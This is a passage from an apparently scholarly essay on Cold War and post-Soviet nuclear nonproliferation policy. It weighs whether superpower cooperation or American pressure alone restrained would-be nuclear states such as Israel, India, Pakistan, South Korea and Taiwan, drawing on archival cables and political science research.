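Two declassified cables in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear* folder on the Soviet Union suggest that the schedule was looser than this, at least at first. In December 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told the embassy in Moscow that American officials had consulted regularly with the Soviets, both in Moscow and in Vienna, where the IAEA has its headquarters. The most recent talks he mentioned were in February 1981, alongside an IAEA board meeting.

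In October 1982 his successor, George Shultz, proposed more formal talks, with full sessions and working groups, to be held in Washington over two or three days starting on 14 December. The last item on his agenda was a decision about a future meeting, which suggests there was no fixed timetable yet, although he may only have wanted to choose a date. The contacts probably go back to the 1970s, but the formal series may have begun only at the end of 1982.

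Shultz chose Richard Kennedy, an ambassador whose confirmation hearing was due a week before the talks, to lead the American side. The most likely leader of the Soviet side is Andranik Petrosyants, the head of the Soviet state committee for atomic energy, because he and Kennedy appear in the same two documents in the Office of the Historian's index for 1985 and 1986. This doesn't prove that he led the talks, since he also dealt with the Americans on other matters. In July 1986, diplomats from both countries confirmed him and the American official Robert Barker as the channel for discussing nuclear tests, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986).

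The talks continued through at least part of the worst period. The published record of a congressional briefing on "recent talks" with the Soviet Union (U.S. Congress, *Briefing*, 1984) is only one page long because the participants then moved into closed session. When Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Geneva in November 1985, they called the regular consultations "businesslike and constructive" and said they intended to continue them (joint statement, American Presidency Project).

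### What the officials discussed

At first Moscow seems to have been keener than Washington to cooperate. In February 1981, little more than a year after the invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet officials made detailed proposals for bringing more states into the NPT, controlling nuclear exports and strengthening the IAEA. They later complained that Washington had been slow to respond. Haig thought the complaint was a little unfair, because the Americans had replied, but he admitted that their reply was not detailed.

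The Soviets also suggested reconvening the London suppliers' group to expand its guidelines. The United States and the other main Western suppliers also wanted tighter controls, but they refused because they feared that developing countries would accuse them of discrimination if the group met formally. This helps explain why the group did not meet between 1978 and 1991.

The United States and the Soviet Union had few disagreements about the IAEA. Haig wrote that the Soviets consistently supported better inspections and resisted pressure from developing countries to put more emphasis on sharing technology. Moscow had also wanted the agency to be run by a neutral European who would not be "overly susceptible" to such pressure. American officials also worried about politics at the IAEA, especially recent efforts to suspend Israel.

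Shultz's 1982 agenda was technical. One working group would discuss inspections and the international storage of plutonium. The other would clarify the list of exports that require safeguards and discuss dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The two sides would also discuss the Soviet Union's plan to voluntarily open some of its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, as the United States had already offered to do.

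The agenda named no country that might be trying to build a bomb. It also had no item on sharing intelligence, although Potter and Bidgood count intelligence among the things the superpowers exchanged during the Cold War. The clearest example of such sharing is still the Soviet warning about South Africa in 1977. In 1981 Haig was prepared to tell Moscow that Libya was seeking a nuclear explosive, but his instructions included no evidence for this.

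### Did any third state change course?

Cooperating on individual countries was difficult. Haig wrote that Soviet and American interests diverged in "specific problem country cases" where their political aims conflicted. He complained that Moscow had been unwilling to press India, but the points he gave Ambassador Arthur Hartman to raise with Gromyko did not mention India.

| | Haig's instructions, December 1981 | What the country did |
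|---|---|---|
| **Libya** | Expect Moscow to limit its nuclear help tightly, and to take back used research-reactor fuel | Sought a bomb, on and off, until 2003 |
| **Cuba** | Ask Moscow to keep urging it to join the Latin American nuclear-free zone | Signed that treaty in 1995 |
| **India** | No request | Tested nuclear weapons in 1998 |
| **Israel, South Africa, Pakistan** | Defend American policy if the Soviets raised them | Kept or built nuclear weapons |

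The requests about Libya and Cuba fit the theory quite well, since Washington was asking a patron to restrain its clients. But Moscow already had a policy of taking back used fuel from Eastern Europe, so even Soviet agreement on Libya would not show that the request had made a difference. Cuba signed only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. On Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, Haig was preparing to defend the American record by pointing out that Washington was trying to extend safeguards and was not supplying any of the three with nuclear goods. In these instructions, Washington was mostly asking Moscow to press Soviet clients rather than offering to press its own.

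North Korea is a more promising candidate. It joined the NPT in December 1985, after Moscow made membership a condition of selling it nuclear power reactors. This was real pressure by a patron on a client, but crediting the consultations would require evidence that Moscow set the condition because of what the Americans had said. Moscow had its own reasons not to want a bomb in North Korea, and it had been attaching conditions to reactor sales since the late 1950s.

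The talks may have had more effect on diplomacy among the treaty's members. Timerbaev, the Soviet negotiator, worked closely with American officials at the 1985 NPT review conference, which ended in consensus. In *The 1985 NPT review conference* (1986), American intelligence analysts called the outcome a "significant revalidation" of the treaty, but they still thought the treaty was vulnerable to complaints about disarmament and to unrelated political quarrels. Smooth conferences help a treaty, but accepting a conference document is far easier for a government than giving up a weapons program.

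These records are good evidence that the superpowers wanted the same rules. But none of them shows a third state changing its conduct because of the consultations, so they are quite weak evidence that the superpowers enforced those rules together.

### Why the channel lasted

In their War on the Rocks article, Potter and Bidgood attribute the cooperation's durability to the people involved, the institutions that supported it and the importance both governments gave to nonproliferation. Among the people, Timerbaev is their best example. After the NPT talks, he also worked with Americans on export controls in the 1970s. In *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, he recalls that his bilateral negotiations were mainly with the United States. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was a permanent advocate for nonproliferation within the US government.

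All of this seems plausible, but it is hard to tell which part mattered most. Friendships between negotiators come partly from frequent meetings, so they can't fully explain why the meetings continued. Bidgood and Potter themselves argue that cooperation on nonproliferation leads to more of it. They also chose successful cases for *End of an Era*, so the collection can show what those cases had in common but not whether failures lacked it.

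A simpler explanation is that neither government had to give up much in the nonproliferation talks. They mostly discussed limits on other countries, so Moscow would have gained very little by walking out. At the missile talks, each government was bargaining over its own weapons, and a walkout let it refuse concessions. The nonproliferation meetings were also quiet, so neither government had to defend them in public.

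An earlier negotiation on radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, shows how well the two sides could cooperate when little was at stake. The Soviets had sponsored a United Nations resolution against all new weapons of mass destruction. American officials feared it would cover "virtually anything" and proposed a narrower treaty. After two years the superpowers had a joint draft, which they often defended together against countries that wanted to broaden it, but it never became a treaty.

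Shared interest is the strongest of Potter and Bidgood's three reasons, as long as it includes the lack of a strong competing interest. The war in Afghanistan made Washington depend on Pakistan, which was seeking a bomb, and the United States then largely tolerated Pakistan's nuclear program. The war did not make Moscow depend on any country that was seeking a bomb. By the summer of 1986, the survival of the non-proliferation talks was no longer remarkable, because the superpowers were also holding expert talks on chemical weapons and regional wars and arranging talks on terrorism.

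### The breakdown after 2014

Cooperation expanded greatly after the Soviet Union collapsed. In a chapter of *End of an Era*, Matthew Bunn describes how Americans and Russians worked together from 1991 to 2014 to protect nuclear weapons and materials from theft. That work stopped after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, though the break was less sudden than it may seem.

One program that continued after Russia annexed Crimea returned highly enriched uranium from Soviet-supplied research reactors to Russia. Noah Mayhew, in the same volume, describes eleven shipments from Poland over ten years, totalling about 706 kilograms, the last of them in September 2016. By 2021 the program had removed all such uranium from twelve countries. The United States and Russia extended its legal basis until 2024 in December 2013, which Mayhew points out was just after the crisis in Ukraine began. That was still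 three months before the annexation, so the later shipments are better evidence of resilience than the extension.

Mayhew's explanation is mostly about money and interests. The United States paid for most of the work outside Russia, Russia got useful uranium very cheaply, and Poland no longer had to find space for its used fuel. He also suspects that the program survived because few American policymakers had heard of it, which made it an unlikely target. The program changed what third states physically possessed, an effect that the records of the 1980s consultations don't show. Those states consented, so the program is an example of willing compliance and provides little evidence about coercion.

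Even joint pressure on third states continued for a while. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief, and it supported United Nations sanctions on North Korea. Both countries contributed to the breakdown of this cooperation. According to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, it began to falter after the United States abandoned the Iran deal in 2018 and largely collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

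At an NPT meeting in Geneva in 2018, Potter and Bidgood saw how bad relations between the United States and Russia had become. The two delegations quarrelled over chemical attacks in Britain and Syria, missile treaties and NATO's nuclear sharing. The Russian representative suggested that the United States had violated the NPT before it existed, by bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Both governments strongly disliked a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but that did little to unite them.

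Bidgood and Potter think the loss of personal relationships and institutional memory made recovery harder. It probably did, but it doesn't explain the timing very well. The American disarmament agency closed in 1999, but Russia was still helping to restrain Iran in 2015. A change in Russian interests fits the dates better. Russia came to rely on arms from Iran and North Korea for its war in Ukraine, which gave it a reason to protect both countries. The Quincy Institute reports that Russia signed a partnership treaty with Iran, supported North Korea's space program and refused to use its ties with either country to help nuclear negotiations.

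In January 2026 the Quincy Institute gave the Trump administration some fairly basic advice, which was to improve the hotlines with Moscow and Beijing and to accept Russia's offer of a one-year extension to New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. The treaty expired the following month.

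## When did the superpowers let a state go ahead?

Russia protected Iran and North Korea after 2022 because it needed other things from them. For the same reason, both superpowers eased their pressure on some states that wanted a bomb during the Cold War. Israel, India and Pakistan all got nuclear weapons in these conditions. The collusion explanation has trouble accounting for these cases, because it implies that the superpowers should have pressed such states hardest.

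### Israel and the understanding of 1969

American intelligence followed Israel's nuclear program through most of the 1960s. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2018), says that by 1961 Washington expected Israel to have a weapon in 1966 or 1967, and that by 1969 it had concluded Israel had one. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote only that Israel "may already have nuclear weapons", however.

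Moscow expected the Americans to deal with Israel. In April 1968 a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations told a Hungarian colleague that American pressure would probably get Israel to sign the NPT, which would make it possible to bring in the Arab countries too (Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum, Permanent Mission of Hungary to the U.N.* (1968)). This fits the collusion explanation, in which each superpower handles its own friends.

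The Nixon administration debated Israel's nuclear program in secret the following year. Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, called the program "the single most dangerous phenomenon" in an already dangerous region, according to Burr and Cohen (2014), in *Electronic Briefing Book No. 485*. Washington could also withhold the advanced Phantom jets it had agreed to sell Israel, and History News Network reports that officials discussed delaying delivery. Nixon overrode a near consensus of his senior officials and decided that the United States could tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as Israel did not declare it.

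President Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in September 1969. No single document records what they agreed (The Washington Times, 2009), so historians have had to reconstruct it. Israel would not test a weapon or announce that it had one. In return, Nixon probably promised not to press Israel to give up the program or join the NPT. In February 1970 the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told Washington that Israel would not sign, and American visits to the Dimona reactor ended (National Security Archive).

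Washington gave up those visits and its best chance of getting Israel to sign the treaty. In exchange, it avoided a fight with a friendly government while Moscow was becoming more active in the Middle East, which Nuti thinks mattered more to Washington. Kissinger thought it was politically impossible for any Israeli prime minister to give up the bomb. But he also wrote that the United States "may not want to try to" control the program, so inability was only part of the reason Washington let it go ahead.

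If the superpowers' restraint depended on strict exchange, as in the simple repeated game, Moscow should have stopped restraining its own clients once Washington shielded Israel. Yet it went on to join the suppliers' talks in London and to warn Carter about South Africa. The more likely explanation is that Moscow's restraint depended mostly on its own interests in each case. Moscow may never have learned of the understanding, but it could see that Israel had the Phantoms and had not signed the treaty.

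### India and the Soviet change of tone

The Soviet side of the Indian story comes largely from the reports of Hungarian diplomats, to whom Soviet officials spoke fairly openly. Szalontai, whose research Nuti cites, obtained these reports from the Hungarian archives and used such sources in *The Elephant in the Room*.

In June 1967 Soviet officials believed that India could build a bomb within 10 or 11 months of deciding to. They worried that a nuclear-armed India might abandon non-alignment and ally with the United States. India had asked both superpowers for a joint or separate guarantee against nuclear attack, and neither had agreed. The officials also thought Moscow had a strong hold over India, because the Indian armed forces would need Soviet spare parts for at least another decade. But the Hungarian ambassador had the impression that Moscow would sooner start arming Pakistan than stop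 arming India (*Report, Embassy of Hungary in the Soviet Union* (1967)).

He was right about Pakistan, which began receiving Soviet arms in 1968. The deliveries were only about a tenth of what India got, and Moscow meant them to encourage Pakistan's drift away from its American alliances. The Soviet government tried to persuade India to join the NPT. It told its ambassador to lobby the leaders of the Indian Communist Party and argue that the spread of nuclear weapons would strengthen the capitalist countries most (*Memo to the Soviet Ambassador to India* (1968)). By August Soviet officials were complaining of India's "very shrill propaganda campaign" against the treaty, but they planned to raise the treaty again because they had heard that some people close to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi favoured signing (*Report, Embassy of Hungary in the Soviet Union* (1968)).

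Their irritation had more to do with Europe than with India. According to Nuti in Maddux's collection, Szalontai found that Moscow feared India's opposition would encourage West Germany to stay out as well. The lobbying probably had little chance of success because, according to IDSA's *NPT@50*, India had decided to reject the treaty before the superpowers presented their joint draft in March 1968.

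When India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, Moscow did not criticize it. The ambassadors of the socialist countries in New Delhi agreed among themselves to accept India's assurance that the explosion was peaceful. A senior Indian official thanked them for not confronting his government, even though their countries had signed the NPT (*Telegram No. 118, Embassy of Hungary in India* (1974)).

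A Soviet disarmament official gave the Hungarians a different account that August. He said that India had told Moscow about the test beforehand and that Moscow had "applied strong pressure" to prevent it. But Gandhi was politically weak at home, he said, and her fall would have been much worse for the Soviet Union than an Indian bomb. He added that the test had strengthened her and that Moscow also hoped it would reduce Chinese influence in the region (*Telegram No. 84, Permanent Mission of Hungary to the U.N. in Geneva* (1974)).

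His claim about the pressure is hard to judge, because he was speaking three months later, to an ally, about a test that embarrassed a sponsor of the NPT. *Interaction on Nuclear Nonproliferation in South Asia* (Topychkanov 2025) cites a 1974 American assessment that found no sign that the Soviets knew of the test in advance. This is weak evidence against him, because the test took American intelligence by surprise. If Moscow did press India, it apparently did so without risking their arms relationship, though arms were the main thing it could have withheld.

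Szalontai explains the change since 1968 by arguing that West Germany no longer depended on the outcome and that a nuclear India might help balance China. Nuti's summary places West Germany's ratification of the NPT before the Indian test, which is a little early, since the Munich Security Conference dates Germany's legal renunciation to 1975. But West Germany had at least signed by 1974, so Moscow had much less to fear. The Soviet quarrel with China had also become more dangerous, with fighting on the border in 1969. Either change could explain the Soviet silence.

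Washington was quiet too. Its diplomats in New Delhi had instructions to take a "low-key" tone with journalists, and it granted India new economic aid and debt relief, as Carnegie and Carson describe in an appendix. American analysts privately expected India to go on to build weapons in secret. The United States had no arms sales or food aid to India that it could cut off. It had also paid little attention beforehand, and an official review found "no sense of urgency" about whether India was preparing a test (NDTV (2011)).

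Apart from tightening export rules, the superpowers imposed hardly any cost on India for what it had already done.

### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

Pakistan's nuclear program was in large part a response to India's. In 1964 the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission predicted that a sixth nuclear state would lead to a seventh. According to Topychkanov, Pakistan's main reasons for seeking nuclear weapons were its defeat by India in the 1971 war and India's 1974 test. Pakistan also offered to join the NPT if India did. The offer was partly propaganda, because Pakistan could be fairly sure that India would refuse, but it looks a lot like Sweden's attitude to West Germany. On that reading, leniency towards India made Pakistan unwilling to forgo nuclear weapons when it might otherwise have done so.

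At first the United States tried hard to stop Pakistan's nuclear program. It imposed sanctions, offered military equipment and, according to press reports, considered attacking Pakistani nuclear plants. Pakistan wanted a guarantee against India, which the United States would not give. But after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for supplying the Afghan resistance. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to the nuclear program but that "we will now set that aside for the time being" (quoted by Brands in Maddux's collection).

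The Reagan administration agreed in 1981 to give Pakistan 3.2 billion dollars in economic and military aid over six years. By 1983 American officials thought Pakistan could have a weapon by 1985 or 1986. In 1985 Congress made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. American officials concluded in 1986 that Pakistan had nuclear weapons capability, but presidents still certified each year that it had no device. In October 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, George H. W. Bush declined to do so and most of the aid stopped.

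Moscow also opposed a Pakistani bomb, and as relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants. But it had little to offer, or withhold from, a country that was helping to fight its army. The invasion had also in effect removed most of the American pressure on a program both superpowers disliked. China, meanwhile, was helping Pakistan build the bomb.

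At the United Nations, the superpowers voted in line with their friendships. After 1977 the United States supported every Pakistani resolution for a nuclear-free zone in South Asia, which India opposed. The Soviet Union abstained on them until it collapsed.

### Did Washington fall back on a second aim?

Nuti concludes from these cases that nonproliferation was a "luxury" both superpowers could pursue when nothing more urgent stood in the way. The timing of American aid to Pakistan supports him particularly well, since American pressure on Pakistan eased when the Afghan war began and returned when it ended.

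In a 2015 article on Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, the political scientists Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argue that the United States tried to prevent each program and, when it failed, bargained to keep the new nuclear state from testing its weapons or declaring them openly. A test might have provoked the state's neighbours and made American policy look powerless, so they see these bargains as part of nonproliferation policy rather than a retreat from it.

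| | First open nuclear test | Openly acknowledged its weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Israel** | None | Never |
| **South Africa** | None | 1993, after dismantling them |
| **Pakistan** | 1998 | 1998 |

That is a respectable result, even allowing for suspicions that South Africa and Israel secretly tested a device over the Atlantic in 1979. It is less clear how much credit Washington deserves. Pakistan tested about two weeks after India's tests of May 1998, so India's earlier restraint may have done more to keep Pakistan from testing than any promise Pakistan had made to the Americans. Israel had its own reason not to declare its weapons openly, since doing so would have put pressure on Arab governments to respond.

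Nuti mainly objects that the article overstates the continuity found in Rabinowitz's own book, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*. The book describes administrations with quite different priorities. Carter cared about the NPT and disliked making exceptions, while Nixon and Reagan were more willing to bargain with states that could help against the Soviet Union. Nuti thinks the article loses this variation and the Cold War reasons for it. Macdonald similarly suspects that the United States would have gone further if these countries had been less useful, perhaps by making the Phantom sale depend on Israel's signing the NPT.

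Both sides may be right, because they address different questions. Rabinowitz and Miller have good evidence that American officials kept wanting less proliferation, while Nuti asks what those officials would sacrifice for it. The collusion explanation depends on Nuti's question, because enforcement means penalizing states that build a bomb, and a state that can keep its weapons, aid and fighter jets by staying quiet faces little penalty.

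### Hiding a violation to protect the rule

Another reason for the silence, according to Carnegie and Carson, is that exposing a violation can lead other states to break the rule too. A neighbour may feel threatened and arm itself, and states further away may conclude that violations are common and carry little disgrace. Governments usually assume that exposure strengthens a rule, because it lets others punish the violator.

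Their model has an enforcer, a violator and a third government that doesn't know what the violator has done. Suppose the violator won't give up its bomb and, with invented numbers, that the enforcer values each of the other two states' compliance at 10 and loses 1 by hiding a violation. If the third government would build a bomb on learning of the violation, the enforcer gets 9 by hiding it and 0 by exposing it. If the third government wouldn't react, the enforcer still gets 9 by hiding the violation but 10 by exposing it. The enforcer should therefore hide a violation only when it can't reverse the violation and other states would copy it.

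The uninformed government must also believe that silence means its neighbour is complying. Suppose it gains 5 points for each of the two states that complies, including itself, and that building a bomb brings it 3 points, or 7 if its neighbour has one too. If the neighbour is complying, the government gets 10 points by complying and 8 by building. If the neighbour is secretly armed, it gets 5 by complying and 7 by building. It will therefore comply only if it thinks its neighbour is more likely to be complying than armed. Each concealment that comes to light makes that harder to believe, and Carnegie and Carson accept that repeated concealment reduces trust in the enforcer.

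They find that Washington concealed what it knew about the nuclear programs of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. Washington also had little hope of stopping Brazil's program, but it publicized that one because the only likely imitator was Argentina, which was already talking with Brazil. For Israel, they have direct evidence of the motive for concealment. Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and officials feared that disclosure would lead Arab states to ask for Soviet nuclear protection or make countries such as India and Japan less willing to sign the NPT.

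But concealment is often hard to distinguish from favouritism. Silence about Israel spared Nixon a quarrel, and silence about Pakistan kept the aid legal. India is a better case for telling them apart, because it was not a close friend of the United States in 1974, yet Washington still played down the military significance of its nuclear test. Even so, American indifference and weak leverage could explain much of that silence. The model also has only one informed enforcer, whereas each superpower can expose what the other is hiding, as Moscow did when TASS publicized the South African program in 1977.

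### What the exceptions do to the theory

The superpowers relaxed their pressure on some of the states that most wanted a bomb. This weakens the strong form of the argument, that pressure explains why states adhered to the treaty.

A patron's leverage and competing needs seem to predict the outcome better than the client's strategic value does. Limiting the theory to states of low strategic value would wrongly exclude West Germany and South Korea. West Germany was about as valuable an ally as Washington had, and South Korea mattered a great deal too, yet the United States restrained both. They depended on American troops for their defence, and restraining them did not interfere with a more urgent American aim. By contrast, Israel had no American troops to lose and had a bomb or was close to one by 1969, while Pakistan had become indispensable to a war.

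Verdier's prediction fits the number of states that stayed out much better than it fits their treatment. The mixed form can tolerate a few escapes, and Israel, India and Pakistan would fit his excluded tier if staying out had hurt them much. But Israel got jets, India got debt relief, and Pakistan got billions of dollars.

The cases are less damaging to the idea of collusion itself. Neither superpower won over a client in these cases by rescuing it from serious pressure by the other. Enforcement usually failed because a patron stopped pressing its own friend, or never pressed very hard. That still breaches the bargain as Coe and Vaynman describe it, but it didn't start the bidding war that would have made enforcement impossible.

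The exceptions also did not set off a general rush to build nuclear weapons. SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* counts more than twenty states that have considered nuclear weapons since 1970, of which only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today. Pakistan is the only clear case of a state that went ahead after another had been allowed to. By 1990 Washington and Moscow were jointly calling for nonproliferation in South Asia. Russia cancelled a sale of rocket engines to India under American pressure in the 1990s, but India and Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

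## Could American pressure alone explain the record?

American pressure on Pakistan rose and fell with Washington's own needs, regardless of what Moscow wanted. This suggests a simpler explanation than collusion. The United States may have stopped most would-be nuclear states by itself, mainly by pressing governments that depended on it, and Soviet behaviour may have made little difference.

### A third strand of American strategy

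In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths since 1945 to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. With both friends and enemies, it used treaties and norms, coercion through sanctions and preventive military action, and assurance through alliances and security guarantees. Scholars rarely connect these policies, but Gavin thinks they all served to protect the United States from nuclear attack and preserve its freedom to act abroad.

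Most accounts of American strategy after 1945 emphasize containment, which meant stopping the expansion of Soviet power, and openness, which meant building an open international economy. Gavin treats inhibition as a third strand with its own motives. The NPT illustrates why he might need a third, since containment alone would hardly have led Washington to work with Moscow to restrain West Germany, one of the main allies it was defending against Moscow.

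In this account, cooperation with the Soviet Union was one more American tool. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, adopt Gavin's phrase and list building the nonproliferation regime with Moscow among American successes, along with sanctions and the coercion of allies. But in the collusion explanation, Moscow was a partner that could have wrecked the policy by refusing to cooperate.

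In a later book, *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, Gavin (2019) writes that research on these American efforts has done much to undermine the grand bargain explanation. But that research is much less useful for choosing between American pressure and collusion, since both theories imply that Washington would press its allies.

### South Korea

In 1969 President Nixon announced that Asian allies should do more for their own defence, and he began to reduce American forces abroad. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, responded by seeking at least the ability to build a bomb quickly. According to Gheorghe, Park's government approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant, which together would have suited a weapons program better than American reactors. American intelligence thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

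One American official saw "no need to pussyfoot" with the South Koreans, but the Ford administration first offered them an inducement, a reprocessing centre that several countries would share. South Korea welcomed the idea, apparently hoping to play the suppliers off against one another, so Washington turned to the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw its offer if somebody compensated it. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal.

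Washington also threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea and to withhold financing for reactors it had already sold there. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, in the middle of this campaign, and began to back down in January 1976. That May, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld still warned that the United States would review the whole relationship if South Korea insisted on developing nuclear weapons.

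The success was less complete than it looked, because South Korea was still violating safeguards in the early 1980s, as Lanoszka (2018) writes in *Atomic Assurance*. In 1977, when President Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that Washington could prevent a weapons program by offering South Korea the "nuclear umbrella" it gave Japan. This baffled the American ambassador, because South Korea already had that protection. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal. Gheorghe writes that South Korean scientists had by then tried enriching uranium in a laboratory and found they could not make enough for a bomb, and that by 1981 the new president, Chun Doo-hwan, had decided to end the effort.

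### Taiwan

Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970, but it had been interested in nuclear weapons since China's first test. It bought a heavy-water research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that produced plutonium for India's 1974 test. It also looked for a reprocessing plant in Western Europe and built a small reprocessing laboratory.

Taiwan depended on the United States for arms, protection from China and fuel for its first nuclear power stations. In September 1976 its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised the American ambassador that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel. In 1977 the Carter administration made further nuclear cooperation depend on dismantling the laboratory, and Taiwan complied. But in January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, defected to the United States with evidence of continuing secret work. Washington then made Taiwan shut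 the reactor.

### Did Moscow matter in either case?

Moscow had hardly any opportunity in South Korea and a slightly better one in Taiwan. The Soviet Union and China were bitter enemies by the late 1960s, and Victor Louis, a journalist who often acted for the Soviet government, visited Taipei in 1968. But Moscow recognized the government in Beijing as China's, and open support for Taiwan would have worsened a dangerous quarrel. Moscow's failure to rescue Taiwan from American pressure is therefore weak evidence of a deal with Washington.

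Gheorghe gives more credit to the suppliers' group, which included Moscow, and describes South Korea as constrained by the group's new rules. This is doubtful, because Washington had already obtained the French commitment to withdraw in 1975, before the group adopted its guidelines. The guidelines also called only for restraint in selling reprocessing plants. France and Canada changed their positions after direct American pressure.

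Soviet behaviour may have mattered indirectly, though. American officials feared that a South Korean bomb would lead Moscow or Beijing to give nuclear weapons to North Korea. If Moscow had already been doing so, Washington would have found it much harder to tell the South not to build its own. So Moscow's restraint towards its client probably made the American task easier, even if Moscow had no part in the pressure on South Korea.

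### Sanctions that nobody sees

South Korea and Taiwan are unusual because Washington stopped programs that had already begun. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) argues that sanctions had most of their effect earlier, when governments were deciding whether to start a program. He studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and examined South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

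In the late 1970s Congress passed laws requiring sanctions on countries that took certain steps towards a bomb, which made the threat much more believable. Governments that relied on American trade, aid or troops then had a strong reason not to start a weapons program. The countries that did start one were mostly isolated and had little to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed. They succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14 percent, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review of Miller's later book *Stopping the Bomb* (in Saunders, Coe et al., *Roundtable XI-9*, 2019).

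A policy of threatening sanctions can work well and still have such a poor record. Suppose fifteen countries would start weapons programs if they faced no threat of sanctions, and ten of them depend on the United States. A credible threat deters nine of those ten. The tenth thinks Washington is bluffing, starts a program and gives it up when sanctions arrive. The five that don't depend on the United States start programs and continue them despite sanctions. Washington has imposed sanctions on six countries and stopped one, a success rate of 17 percent, but its policy has prevented or ended ten of the fifteen programs.

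South Korea and Taiwan resemble the tenth country because they began their nuclear weapons programs before the new laws and did not expect serious penalties. Sanctions can also succeed when they are broader than a government expected, which is how Miller explains Iraq's retreat and, at least for a time, Iran's.

Threats also have to be conditional to work. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that a target gives in only if it expects compliance to spare it the punishment. He cites estimates that American threats of all kinds have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time. South Korea had reason to expect that complying would spare it, because Washington promised to keep its troops there. A government that Washington wants to overthrow has much less reason to expect this.

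Nuclear power programs add to American leverage over the countries that have them. In a 2017 article, Miller found that these countries had not been significantly more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they did. Importing reactors gives foreign intelligence agencies more to watch, and a country that generates electricity with foreign equipment has more to lose from sanctions.

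### How much did the threats explain?

Nearly a dozen countries started a nuclear weapons program between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the following decades, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) attributes the decline largely to the deterrent effect of sanctions. If he is right, pressure mattered much more than the number of visible confrontations suggests. This would support the strong form's claim that pressure explains most restraint, but the pressure would have come from one superpower instead of two.

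An obvious objection is that countries dependent on the United States usually also had its protection and so had less need for a bomb. Miller reasonably answers that many of them already had that protection in the 1960s, but the link between dependence and restraint appeared only after Congress strengthened the threat. He also finds that dependence and NPT membership were each associated with fewer weapons programs when he included both in the same statistical model.

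But the suppliers' group began work at almost the same time as the new laws. Julia Macdonald points out in Saunders and colleagues' collection that this makes the effect of American sanctions hard to isolate. Miller replies that the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters all belonged to the group, so its rules should have restrained countries in every camp. Yet since the late 1970s no state firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons program, while several others have. This pattern is probably the best single piece of evidence for his view.

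Another reviewer, the historian Jayita Sarkar, thinks Miller plays down the exceptions. Carter, for example, waived restrictions so that India could keep receiving nuclear fuel. She also doubts that American threats hurt Western Europe and Japan much in the 1970s, when Washington needed their help with the world economy. Miller answers that American allies in Europe sold enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, but that there are no clear cases of their governments doing so afterwards. Closer cooperation among suppliers could explain that change just as well.

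### Lanoszka's doubts about alliances

Lanoszka accepts that alliances help prevent proliferation but thinks scholars give Washington too much credit. Of the thirty or so states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half were aligned with the United States. Britain and France built them, and Washington had severe difficulty restraining West Germany and Japan.

He also questions whether other countries learned anything from the most famous success. Washington kept its pressure on South Korea and Taiwan quiet to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may not have noticed. South Korea was easy to pressure because its program was at an early stage. The United States was also improving relations with China, so it may have wanted stability in Korea more than nonproliferation for its own sake. This last argument challenges Gavin as well as Miller.

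Lanoszka argues that allies judge an American guarantee largely by the conventional forces stationed nearby, and that sudden withdrawals make them consider other options. South Korea fits this well, since Washington helped create the demand for a bomb that it later suppressed. Threatening to leave altogether could increase an ally's interest in a bomb, so Lanoszka thinks that economic and technological threats work better than military ones, and that Washington can deter interest in nuclear weapons more easily than it can eliminate it later.

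Lanoszka's argument narrows Miller's claim but doesn't refute it. Miller also thinks deterrence works better than rollback, and the threat to withhold reactor financing is the kind of leverage Lanoszka recommends. But if other governments didn't notice what happened to South Korea, most of the deterrence must have come from the American laws of the late 1970s.

### When can great powers close the market?

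Whether American threats work also depends on what other suppliers do. In Gheorghe's theory, great powers can restrain those suppliers only when rivalry among the great powers is mild or when one of them dominates. She tested this by identifying the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants.

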